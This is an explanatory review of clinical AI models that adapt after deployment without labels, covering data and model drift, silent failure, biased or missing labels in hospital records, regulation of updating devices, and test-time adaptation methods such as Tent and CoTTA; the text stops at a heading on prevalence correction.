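# Clinical AI models that adapt without labels: drift, silent failure, monitoring and regulation

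## Clinical models that change after deployment

A clinical AI model is software that takes data about a patient, such as a scan, a tissue slide or blood results, and returns a prediction, often the probability of a disease. Developers build one with machine learning, fitting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to past cases whose correct answers they know. Most models then stay fixed, but some can keep changing in the hospital. In unsupervised adaptation, a model changes using only the new cases that come in, without their correct answers. This appeals to developers because hospitals differ from one another and change over time, so a model trained on old cases from elsewhere tends to lose accuracy. But an adapting model can also get worse, and the people who use it may have no way to tell.

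Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a classifier on slides from one hospital to sort small patches of breast tissue into normal and tumour. They then moved it to other hospitals, whose laboratories used different scanners and stains, and let it adapt to the new images without labels. The method, entropy minimisation, adjusts a model so that its predictions become more confident. At one of the new hospitals, tumour made up 50.2% of the patches. The classifier called 37.2% of them tumour before it adapted and 47.6% afterwards, which is closer to the true share but does not prove that it picked the right patches. At another hospital, where the true share was 50.4%, the classifier called 15.0% of patches tumour before it adapted and none afterwards. Researchers call it collapse when an adapting model ends up giving one or a few answers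 whatever the input.

Nielen and colleagues could see the collapse because they used a research dataset with the correct answer for every patch. A hospital newly using the classifier would not have those answers, since the software is there largely to save people from reading each patch. Staff who tracked the rate of tumour calls might notice that it had fallen from 15% to nothing, but they would still have to work out whether the software or the patients had changed.

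### Labels and what they measure

A label, or reference standard, is the best available answer for a case, against which people judge the model's output. It is often a biopsy result, but some cases have no biopsy. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested Fibresolve, a program that reads chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Their label was the diagnosis reached in a multidisciplinary discussion, which drew on surgical tissue for 284 of the 300 patients and on other evidence for the remaining 16. A model's source data are the labelled cases on which developers train and validate it before deployment. For the tumour classifier, these were the slides from the original hospital.

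A few simple measures describe how well a model performs when labels are available. The Fibresolve study reports results for the program's second version. Of the 300 patients, 83 had the disease and 217 had some other lung condition.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Fibresolve flagged 37 of 83, or 44.6%.

Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model clears: 191 of 217, or 88.0%.

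Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. Fibresolve raised 63 flags, and 37 were correct, so its positive predictive value was 58.7%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 5% of patients had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would drop to about 16%.

Calibration measures how closely a model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, whereas the other measures assess its yes-or-no predictions. Of the cases that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.8, about 80% have the condition. A model can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury, in which the ranking stayed accurate while the predicted risks drifted away from the true ones.

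None of these can be calculated without labels, and a single figure is not enough. After its collapse, the tumour classifier classified every patch as normal, which gave it a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%. About half of its answers were still correct because 49.6% of the patches were normal.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the source data and the cases the model is used on. Guan and colleagues define the main kinds in terms of probability. Let $X$ stand for the input, $Y$ for the correct answer, and the subscripts $s$ and $t$ for the source data and the new setting.

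In covariate shift the inputs change while the link between input and answer stays the same:

$$P_s(X) \neq P_t(X), \qquad P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X).$$

The standard example of drift is a new scanner or stain, which can have a large effect on a model. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening evaluation in which a software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images. After the update, the unchanged AI system recommended recalling three times as many women for further tests.

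In prevalence shift the share of patients who have the condition changes, while the condition itself looks the same:

$$P_s(Y) \neq P_t(Y), \qquad P_s(X \mid Y) = P_t(X \mid Y).$$

Guan and colleagues describe a sepsis model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients had sepsis and then used at one where 20% do. The model will underestimate risk at the new hospital. The baseline odds of sepsis are 1 to 9 at the old hospital and 1 to 4 at the new one, so by Bayes' rule each patient's odds should be 2.25 times the model's estimate. A patient it scores at 30% has a true risk of about 49%.

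In concept shift the link between input and answer changes:

$$P_s(Y \mid X) \neq P_t(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose a new guideline lowers the threshold of HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels, at which doctors diagnose diabetes. The same blood result can now mean a different diagnosis, so a model that learned the old rule is wrong about everyone between the two thresholds. A new treatment can similarly make a model's survival predictions wrong.

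Real changes often mix these kinds. Rotalinti and colleagues note that when cancer screening resumed after the COVID-19 pandemic, more of the people screened had cancer, and more of the cancers were advanced.

The distinction matters for adaptation because unlabelled cases show only $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs. If a guideline changes but the patients do not, the inputs stay the same and give a model nothing to adapt to. Covariate shift and prevalence shift both change the inputs, but it can be hard to tell which has occurred. For example, a model might make fewer tumour calls at a new hospital because the stain is unfamiliar, in which case it needs correcting. But the patients could also be healthier, and then adjusting the model to restore the old share of tumour calls would introduce errors.

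### Drift and silent failure

Data drift is a change over time in the cases, while model drift is a change over time in the model's parameters or behaviour. A model with fixed parameters is exposed only to data drift, but an adapting model is exposed to both. Both contributed to the failure at the hospital where the model collapsed, because the new images skewed the predictions and the model's updates then made the skew total.

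A simple way to isolate model drift is to test a model on the same cases at different times. Guan and colleagues report a test in which researchers gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, the same radiology examination questions again after several months. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Because the questions had not changed, the difference must come from the model, although some of it may be the ordinary randomness in how language models produce text.

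Papers use these terms inconsistently. Guan and colleagues call any fall in performance "model drift", and Rotalinti and colleagues classify concept shift as model drift, so a paper that reports model drift may be about a model that never changed.

A silent failure is a wrong output, or a fall in accuracy, that produces no error message, alarm or drop in the model's confidence. In a visible failure, the software crashes or rejects an unreadable image, so users can report the problem to the vendor. Guan and colleagues instead distinguish "soft" failures, which build up gradually as the cases change, from "hard" failures, which a single abnormal input can trigger. A hard failure can also be silent, as when an extreme laboratory value immediately produces a wrong answer with high confidence and no warning.

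Incident reports do little to expose silent failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, keeps a database of adverse events, but *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as one. It cites a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events involving AI devices between 2010 and 2023, which found the reporting system insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. Hospitals' own checks are also limited. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring in radiology as mostly retrospective, with staff labelling a small sample of past cases by hand and comparing the model's answers with those labels.

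### From locked models to adaptation without labels

Deployed models differ in how freely they can change, and in what a new version must pass before it reaches patients.

| Type of model | How it changes | Test of the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | It gives the same output for the same input until someone deliberately replaces it | None needed between replacements |
| Manually retrained on labelled data | People prepare a new version and decide when to release it | Labelled cases, with people reviewing the results |
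| Automatically retrained on labelled data | Software retrains the model as labelled cases accumulate and applies preset release criteria | Labelled cases, possibly with no person reviewing each release |
| Adapted without labels | Software adjusts the model during use, case by case or batch by batch | No labelled cases from the new setting |

A manually retrained model, such as Fibresolve, is locked between releases. Fibresolve's manufacturer took a version that read CT scans alone and added a component that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The release plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to 3.7). These results rule out a serious loss but don't establish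 a gain. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the study doesn't establish how well either version performs on current scanners.

Automatic retraining takes people out of some or all of these decisions but keeps the labelled test. Afdideh and colleagues built a prototype, AEGIS, and ran it on a model that predicts sepsis. AEGIS adds each new batch of labelled cases to the training data, retrains the model, and tests it on the same 4,067 held-out patients each time. It then approves the new version, approves it with conditions, refers it to clinicians or rejects it. At one point the researchers gave it 25,000 records with deliberately corrupted labels and measurements. The retrained model's sensitivity fell to 0.428, below the preset minimum of 0.65, and AEGIS rejected it. Because the researchers designed that batch to fail, the result shows that the approval check works as built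 but is little evidence of how often it would catch natural problems.

Adaptation without labels has no such check. A few hundred labelled patches from the new hospital would have immediately exposed the tumour classifier's collapse. Without labels, the developer loses both the signal that guides the model's changes and the test of whether those changes helped.

### What hospitals use today

Nearly all AI models in clinical use are locked. The FDA has authorised over 1600 AI-based medical devices, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, and radiology accounts for about three-quarters of such devices by Fang and colleagues' figure for December 2025. Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed AI devices as "generally locked" once a regulator has authorised them. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve a locked version, according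 to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. In the European Union, an update can trigger a new assessment, and Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a static model.

Manual retraining is uncommon. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. Since then the FDA has encouraged predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which list future changes and the tests each must pass, so that a manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised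 from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan, as reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The share of devices updated under a plan may be lower, because some manufacturers may not have used theirs yet.

Automatic updating is legally possible in the United States. In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff confirmed that a PCCP can cover changes that software makes to a model automatically, and urged manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency early. As of December 2026, no authorised device is publicly known to work this way. The headline of Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) is weak evidence of an exception. It apparently concerns GE HealthCare software that outlines organs and tumours for cancer treatment, and the site's summary describes AI that can evolve without restarting the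 regulatory process. That description fits updates that engineers prepare under an approved plan at least as well as updates that the software makes by itself.

Adaptation without labels is still at the research stage. Nielen and colleagues ran their experiments on stored collections of tissue slides, mammograms and brain scans, so no patient's care depended on the results. However, counts of authorised devices miss models that hospitals build for their own use. Freyer and colleagues explain that EU law exempts these in-house devices from the usual conformity assessment if they meet certain conditions. A hospital in the EU could therefore be running a self-adjusting model that appears in no public count.

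## Why correct answers are missing, late or misleading in the clinic

A hospital needs labels from its own recent patients to check a deployed model, but it usually has few. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, reviewed 39 publications on the subject, only nine of which described a method tried in clinical use. They attribute the shortage of labels to ethical limits, scarce resources and the time between a prediction and the event it concerns. Hospitals hold many records that look like labels, such as biopsy results, readmissions and radiology reports. But doctors often create these records after seeing the model's output, so they can be wrong in ways that depend on the model.

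### Outcomes that arrive late

If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, staff can't confirm a "no" until the 30 days have passed. A hospital that discharges 20 patients a day makes 600 predictions in that time, so a fault that starts today will affect hundreds of patients before the hospital has one complete day of answers. In cancer screening, a cancer that the model missed may go undetected until the patient develops symptoms or attends the next screening round, often a year or more later.

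The first labels to arrive are also unrepresentative. A patient who returns on day 3 has a label on day 3, but a patient who stays well has none until day 30. Two weeks after discharging a group of patients, the hospital has labels only for those who came back, so every readmission warning it can check looks correct. Analysts can avoid this error by waiting the full 30 days before evaluating the group.

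Late labels are a bigger problem for an adaptive model than for a locked one, because the adaptive model may have changed many times before they arrive. Comparing its earlier predictions with those labels then measures the accuracy of a version that is no longer in use.

### The cost of expert reading

An expert could often label a scan or tissue slide the same day, but expert time is expensive. In the Fibresolve study, for example, specialists had to discuss every patient to produce the label for pulmonary fibrosis. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". It cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

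Hospitals can pay experts to label a sample, or they can use cheaper labels, such as billing codes or one radiologist's routine report. The cheaper labels contain mistakes, and when a disease is rare, a few mistakes distort the results a lot. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a model classifies every patient correctly. If the routine labels wrongly list 2% of the 950 healthy patients as diseased, that adds 19 false cases. The model then appears to find only 50 of 69 cases, a sensitivity of 72%. Andersen and colleagues suggest that when a label is this doubtful, it may be better to monitor patient outcomes than the model's agreement with the label.

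### Follow-up of only some patients

Some labels require a procedure that doctors can't justify for everyone. For example, they will biopsy a patient the model flags but have little reason to biopsy one it clears. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests.

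Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the model flags 80 of them. Doctors biopsy everyone the model flags and 5% of the others. They confirm the 80 flagged cases and, on average, find one of the 20 the model missed. Then the model drifts and flags only 50 of every 100 diseased patients.

| Per 100 diseased patients | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and confirmed by biopsy | 80 | 50 |
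| Missed by the model | 20 | 50 |
| Missed cases that a biopsy finds (average) | 1 | 2.5 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80/81 = 99% | 50/52.5 = 95% |

A 30-point fall in sensitivity appears in the hospital's figures as a fall of about four points. If $s$ is the true sensitivity and $v$ is the share of unflagged patients who get a biopsy, then

$$\text{measured sensitivity} = \frac{s}{s + v(1-s)}.$$

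When $v$ is small, the result stays near 100% for almost any value of $s$. Chance can raise it further. With 20 missed cases and a 5% chance of biopsy for each, there is a 36% chance that doctors find none of them and the hospital calculates a sensitivity of 100%.

Measured specificity, by contrast, is too low. If the example also includes 900 healthy patients and the model wrongly flags 90 of them, its true specificity is 90%. But doctors biopsy all 90 false alarms and only about 40 of the 810 patients the model correctly cleared, so the measured specificity is about 31%. Positive predictive value is the one measure that stays accurate, because every flagged patient has a label. In this example it would fall from 47% to 36% after the drift. A hospital that tracked it would have a warning, although the same fall could mean that the disease had become rarer.

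If doctors choose the 5% at random, the hospital can correct the figure by counting each missed case they find as 20. It then has 80 flagged cases and 20 missed ones, which gives the true 80%. But doctors usually biopsy an unflagged patient because something about the patient worries them, and such patients are more likely than the rest to have the disease. Multiplying those cases by 20 would make the model look worse than it is.

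Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this correction to a model that is about to move to a new hospital. The old hospital has labels for only some patients, and the new one has none. They show that the model's average error at the new hospital equals

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{P_t(X)}{P_s(X)} \cdot \frac{D}{\pi(X)} \cdot L\right],$$

where the average runs over patients at the old hospital. $L$ is the model's error on a patient, $D$ is 1 if the patient has a label and 0 if not, and $\pi(X)$ is the probability that a patient with features $X$ gets one. The first fraction gives more weight to the kinds of patients who are common at the new hospital. The second is the factor of 20 from the biopsy example, now allowed to vary from patient to patient. In experiments on intensive care records, an improved version of this estimate followed the true error more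 closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

The formula assumes that doctors' choice of whom to test depends only on features in the record, and that the two hospitals differ only by covariate shift. Ulichney and Coston note that neither assumption can be tested directly from the data. The method also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of getting a label. If doctors never biopsy patients whom the model clears, no weighting can recover the missed cases.

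### Treatment that changes the outcome

Many models predict an event that doctors then try to prevent. If the doctors succeed, a correct warning goes into the record as a false alarm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model warns that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level.

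Suppose a model warns that 100 patients will develop low blood pressure, and 60 of them would do so without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the warnings with treatment that prevents 40 of those cases. The hospital's records then show 20 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 20% when it is really 60%. The records also understate sensitivity. If the model missed 15 cases among the patients it didn't flag, its true sensitivity is 60 out of 75, or 80%, but the sensitivity calculated from the records is 20 out of 35, or 57%.

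Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued more generally in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2019 that the better a model and the treatment it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warned that refitting the model to the new data may not be the best response, and the sepsis example suggests why. A model refitted to those records would put the risk of similar patients at about 20% instead of 60%. If the alert threshold were 30%, the alerts for these patients would stop. Doctors who relied on the alerts would no longer give the extra treatment, and the 40 cases it had been preventing would return.

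Alerts change how clinicians treat patients, which makes routine performance figures hard to interpret. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes TREWS, a sepsis alert system that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often, and that researchers found to reduce deaths in hospital. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) notes that a model deployed nationally at the US Veterans Health Administration lost positive predictive value over time and produced more false positives. Both trends could come from a failing model or from one whose warnings prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome.

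Treatment decisions can also make a prediction come true. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient therefore doesn't get ECMO and dies, and the death counts as a correct prediction. When developers retrain the model on such cases, its estimate for the next transplant patient falls to zero. Even if ECMO has since improved enough to save these patients, the hospital will have no data to show it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) argues formally that a model can predict accurately while the decisions based on it harm patients. A monitor that tracks accuracy would therefore not detect the harm.

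### Readers influenced by the model's output

In radiology and pathology the label is often a person's judgement, and that person may have seen the model's answer first. Suppose a model flags 100 scans and 60 of them show disease. A radiologist who hasn't seen the flags might reject the other 40. A radiologist who has seen them and wrongly accepts 20 of those 40 will confirm 80 scans in total, so the model's positive predictive value will appear to be 80% instead of 60%. Seeing the model's answer can also affect outcomes that look objective. Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper lists this among the biases in monitoring readmissions, since emergency staff may be more likely to readmit a patient the model rated high-risk.

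*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated what happens when developers retrain a model on labels that it has influenced. The simulation used records of 31,269 stays at a Boston intensive care unit, where about 10% of patients died. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulation changed that patient's label to "died", with a probability that depended on how much clinicians trusted the model. This was meant to represent patients who get palliative care instead of treatment, but the same calculation applies when a clinician copies the model's answer as the label.

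With full trust, the false positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model predicted would die) kept rising over successive updates when measured on separate patients with clean labels. It rose even though the researchers reset the alert threshold after every update to hold the rate at 20%, because they could set the threshold only on the available records, in which the wrongly labelled patients no longer counted as false positives. In one of these experiments, a common summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), stayed flat throughout. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. It measures ranking, so it doesn't change when everyone's score rises together.

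Adam and colleagues also found that a model trained on the first two years of data and never changed did worse than one retrained every year on clean labels, but better than one retrained every year on influenced labels. The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch of cases. Retraining on all past data, including the original training set, slowed the rise. Retraining on the latest year alone was among the worst options, although other researchers had recommended it as the best way to cope with a change of record system at the same hospital. The most effective remedy, though crude, was to exclude from the retraining data every patient the model had flagged.

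Adam and colleagues acknowledge that these results are a worst case, because if clinicians fully trust the model, every false prediction of death becomes a recorded death. When clinicians followed the model only part of the time, the false positive rate rose more slowly.

### Retraining and monitoring on affected records

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, simulated the case in which treatment works. They used 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, and modelled what happens when doctors act on predictions of death or acute kidney injury. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

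- A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.
- A new model for death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when developers trained it after a kidney-injury model had already been in use.
- When a hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* gives the losses of specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. They arise because the retrained model learns from patients who arrived very ill and survived thanks to an alert, which weakens the link between severe illness and death. The second scenario matters most for a hospital that buys models from several vendors, because a developer could train a new model on apparently fresh data and still inherit distorted labels from another company's product.

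The treatment effects were simulated, so the figures indicate how large the loss could be and don't measure it in a working hospital. Retraining can also help. In 2022, Feng and colleagues tested a monitor on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using past records of 2,434 patients. With the model locked, the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they instead retrained the model after every ten patients, its AUC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63, and the monitor detected no change in calibration.

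That monitor avoided treatment effects by using only patients who received standard care. Their outcomes are unaltered, but the model considered most of them low-risk. The method still works if doctors' decisions, among patients with the same predicted risk, don't depend on anything else that affects the outcome, or if the selection distorts the results by the same amount over time. The second condition can fail because doctors' trust in the model changes with experience. Even when the conditions hold, high trust can delay the alarm. In simulations where doctors treated nearly every patient with a predicted risk above 50% and the drift was concentrated in high-risk patients, the alarm came much later because the patients whose risk had changed most were missing from the monitored data.

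Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper tested what happens when a monitor ignores the problem. They simulated a readmission model whose warnings lead doctors to schedule a follow-up visit, then introduced a sudden drift and compared several monitors in twelve settings. A monitor that used the recorded outcomes without adjusting for the effect of those visits was the fastest to raise an alarm when the drift affected all patients, but among the slowest in other settings. It was fastest in the first case partly because follow-up visits had already lowered the measured positive predictive value before any drift began.

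More recently, researchers have looked for data that the model hasn't influenced. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often treat everyone above a fixed risk score, which leaves no untreated high-risk patients for comparison. They use randomised trials instead, because patients in the control group don't get the intervention and their outcomes are a fair test of the model. They also reweight the treated patients so that they can be included, which made it easier to pick the better of two models from a small trial. However, trials are expensive, and it is hard to justify withholding an effective treatment just to test a model.

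Another approach is to work out whether the model itself caused a change in the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, describes a detection method designed to separate a model's influence from outside causes. It also describes a monitoring framework based on causal reasoning, which works only if researchers can identify the model's effect on outcomes from the data.

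Records that look like labels can be as bad as no labels at all. A hospital without labels at least knows that it can't measure accuracy, whereas the hospital in the biopsy example would calculate a sensitivity of 95% and keep using a model that misses half of all cases. Retraining on records the model has influenced is worse, because it builds the error into the next version. A labelled test like the one in AEGIS would catch this only if the model hadn't influenced the test's labels. To judge that, a hospital needs to know which patients' care a prediction affected, and Vaid and colleagues recommend that health systems start recording this.

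## How a model updates itself without labels

A model that adapts without labels relies on an assumption about how the new cases differ from the source data. Because it uses no records, it can't learn from distorted ones. Most methods are forms of test-time adaptation, in which the model changes while it is in use.

| Method | What it uses from the new hospital | What it changes | Aim of the change | When it works |
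|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing normalisation statistics | A batch of inputs | Means and spreads inside the network | Return internal values to their usual range | The shift affects only those means and spreads |
| Entropy minimisation | Batches of inputs | Often under 1% of parameters | More confident predictions | Confident predictions are more often correct |
| Pseudo-labels from an averaged teacher | A stream of inputs | Some or all parameters | Agreement with the teacher | The teacher is more accurate than the current model |
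| Last-layer methods | A stream of inputs | The final classification layer | Centre each class on the new cases | New cases still group by class |
| Prevalence correction | An estimate of prevalence | Output probabilities | Fit the new prevalence | The condition looks the same as before |
| Score alignment | A few hundred scores | Output scores | Match the spread of source scores | Prevalence and the ranking of patients hold steady |

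### Recomputing normalisation statistics

A neural network converts an image into numbers, called features, and processes them in layers. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation so that later layers receive numbers in the range they were trained on. A locked network takes these means and standard deviations from its source data, so images from a new scanner can produce features outside that range.

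Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the source data, so a value of 12 is normalized to +1. If a new scanner raises every value by 4, the same tissue gives 16, which is normalized to +3 using the old statistics. Recomputing the mean on the new scanner's images gives 14, so 16 is normalized to +1.

A mean from only a few images is unreliable. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix the source mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ new images:

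$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t.$$

They mix the variances in the same way. The number $N$ sets how much weight the source data get. With $N = 16$ and 16 new images, the mean in the example would be 12, which corrects half the shift.

On ImageNet-C, a collection of everyday photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar faults, this method raised a standard network's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Most of the gain came with the first 16 to 32 images. The gain disappeared in networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and the largest of these became slightly less accurate. Hospitals that use models trained on very large datasets may therefore gain little from this method.

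Normalising each batch with its own statistics can remove useful information. In a batch with many tumours, the disease shifts the feature means, and normalisation subtracts part of that shift. A patient's result also depends on which other patients are in the batch.

### Entropy minimisation

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

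$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

It is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, set out the version that most later work builds on. For each batch, the software:

1. recomputes the normalisation statistics;
2. makes its predictions and calculates their average entropy;
3. works out how the entropy would respond to small changes in the scale and shift, two parameters that each normalisation layer applies after normalising;
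4. adjusts these parameters slightly to lower the entropy.

The new parameters take effect with the next batch. All others, more than 99% of the total, stay fixed.

The effect on a single case follows from the formula. Suppose a model gives a probability of disease $p$ with log-odds $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

For a case scored at 0.6, $z$ is 0.405 and the gradient is −0.097. Lowering the entropy means raising $z$, and a step size of 1 raises it to 0.503, which gives a score of 0.623. The calculation does not use the patient's true condition, so the score moves towards 1 whether or not the patient is ill. A case scored at 0.4 moves down to 0.377 in the same way. The gradient is zero at 0.5 and largest in size at about 0.18 and 0.82, so cases the model is already fairly confident about have the most influence.

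In practice, all cases in a batch share the same parameters, and different cases can shift those parameters in opposite directions. Suppose the software can adjust only a constant added to every $z$, and a batch contains cases scored at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The two low scores outweigh the high one, so the update lowers every $z$ by 0.101, and the score of 0.6 falls to 0.576. After four such updates on the same batch, the model calls all three cases negative. If the first patient was ill, the model now misses a disease it had detected. Over many batches, this shift towards the majority answer can end in collapse.

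Tent makes a model more confident because confident predictions tend to be correct more often, as they were on the corrupted photographs in Wang and colleagues' tests. On those photographs, Tent reduced the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was adapted to house numbers in street photographs, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. The model was already wrong about most of the images, so making it more confident reinforced its mistakes.

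Nielen and colleagues explain the effect of Tent's updates geometrically. Tent does not change the final classification layer, so the boundary between classes stays fixed, and each update moves groups of similar cases further from it. This helps if the cases are on the correct side, but if a new stain has already moved tumour patches to the normal side, the updates push them further into it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes variants that skip the most uncertain cases, or that work with a single image by averaging predictions on several altered copies of it.

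### Pseudo-labels and averaged teachers

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used as if it were the correct answer. In the simplest method, the software trains the model on the pseudo-label for every case where the model's confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.9. The threshold matters because, when the model is unsure, a pseudo-label produces a larger gradient than entropy does. If the software accepted the case scored at 0.6 as diseased, the gradient of the usual training loss would be $p - 1 = -0.4$, about four times as large as the entropy gradient.

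Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called CoTTA that gets its pseudo-labels from a more stable copy of the model. The software starts with two identical copies, a teacher and a student. For each batch:

1. The teacher makes a prediction, which is also the output that users see. If the original source model has low confidence in the image, the software averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered versions.
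2. The software adjusts all of the student's parameters to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.
3. It moves the teacher's parameters $\theta'$ slightly towards the student's parameters $\theta$, using $\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\theta' + (1-\alpha)\theta$. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way.
4. It gives each student parameter a 1% chance of returning to its original value. After 100 batches, about 63% of the parameters have done so at least once.

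The teacher is in effect an average of many past students, so one bad batch has little influence on it. The approach works if that average is more accurate than the latest student. The researchers tested it by running a model through 15 kinds of image fault in sequence without resetting it. The unadapted model had an error rate of 46.4%. Tent's error rate averaged 60.9% and reached 90.4% on the last fault, while CoTTA's averaged 32.5%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics, a much simpler method, gave an error rate of 35.4%.

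*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) casts doubt on one of CoTTA's components, the averaging of pseudo-labels over many altered images. It compared averaging over 32 altered images with using just one. Accuracy was similar and declined in much the same way over long sequences. On one dataset, using a single image was 2% to 4% more accurate.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SAM-aware Test-time Adaptation for Universal Medical Image Segmentation*, applied teacher and student models to medical scans. They started from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in images, and updated it after each scan. The updates change the part that reads the user's prompt, 12 numbers that control the image's contrast, and a small set of added parameters in the part that reads the image. One aim of the updates is to raise the model's own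 estimate of how good its outline is. The researchers froze the part that produces this estimate, because otherwise the model could learn to raise the estimate without drawing better outlines.

### Last-layer methods

Unlike Tent, which changes the features but not the class boundary, a last-layer method changes only the boundary. The CoTTA paper by Wang and colleagues mentions one that updates the final layer using "pseudo-prototypes". A prototype is a typical set of features for a class. The method estimates it from the cases the model itself assigns to that class, then assigns each new case to the class with the nearest prototype.

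Suppose one feature averages 8 in tumour patches and 2 in normal ones, and the model sets its boundary halfway between them, at 5. A new stain lowers every value by 2, so the model misclassifies a tumour patch that now has a value of 4.5 as normal. The new patches it labels tumour average 6.4, and those it labels normal average 0.6. Using these averages as prototypes moves the boundary to 3.5, and the model classifies the patch correctly again.

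Updating so few parameters is quick and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. But the method works only if the two groups stay separate and most of the initial predictions are correct. If the stain had moved most tumour patches below 5, the "normal" prototype would be an average of both kinds of tissue.

### Correcting for a changed prevalence

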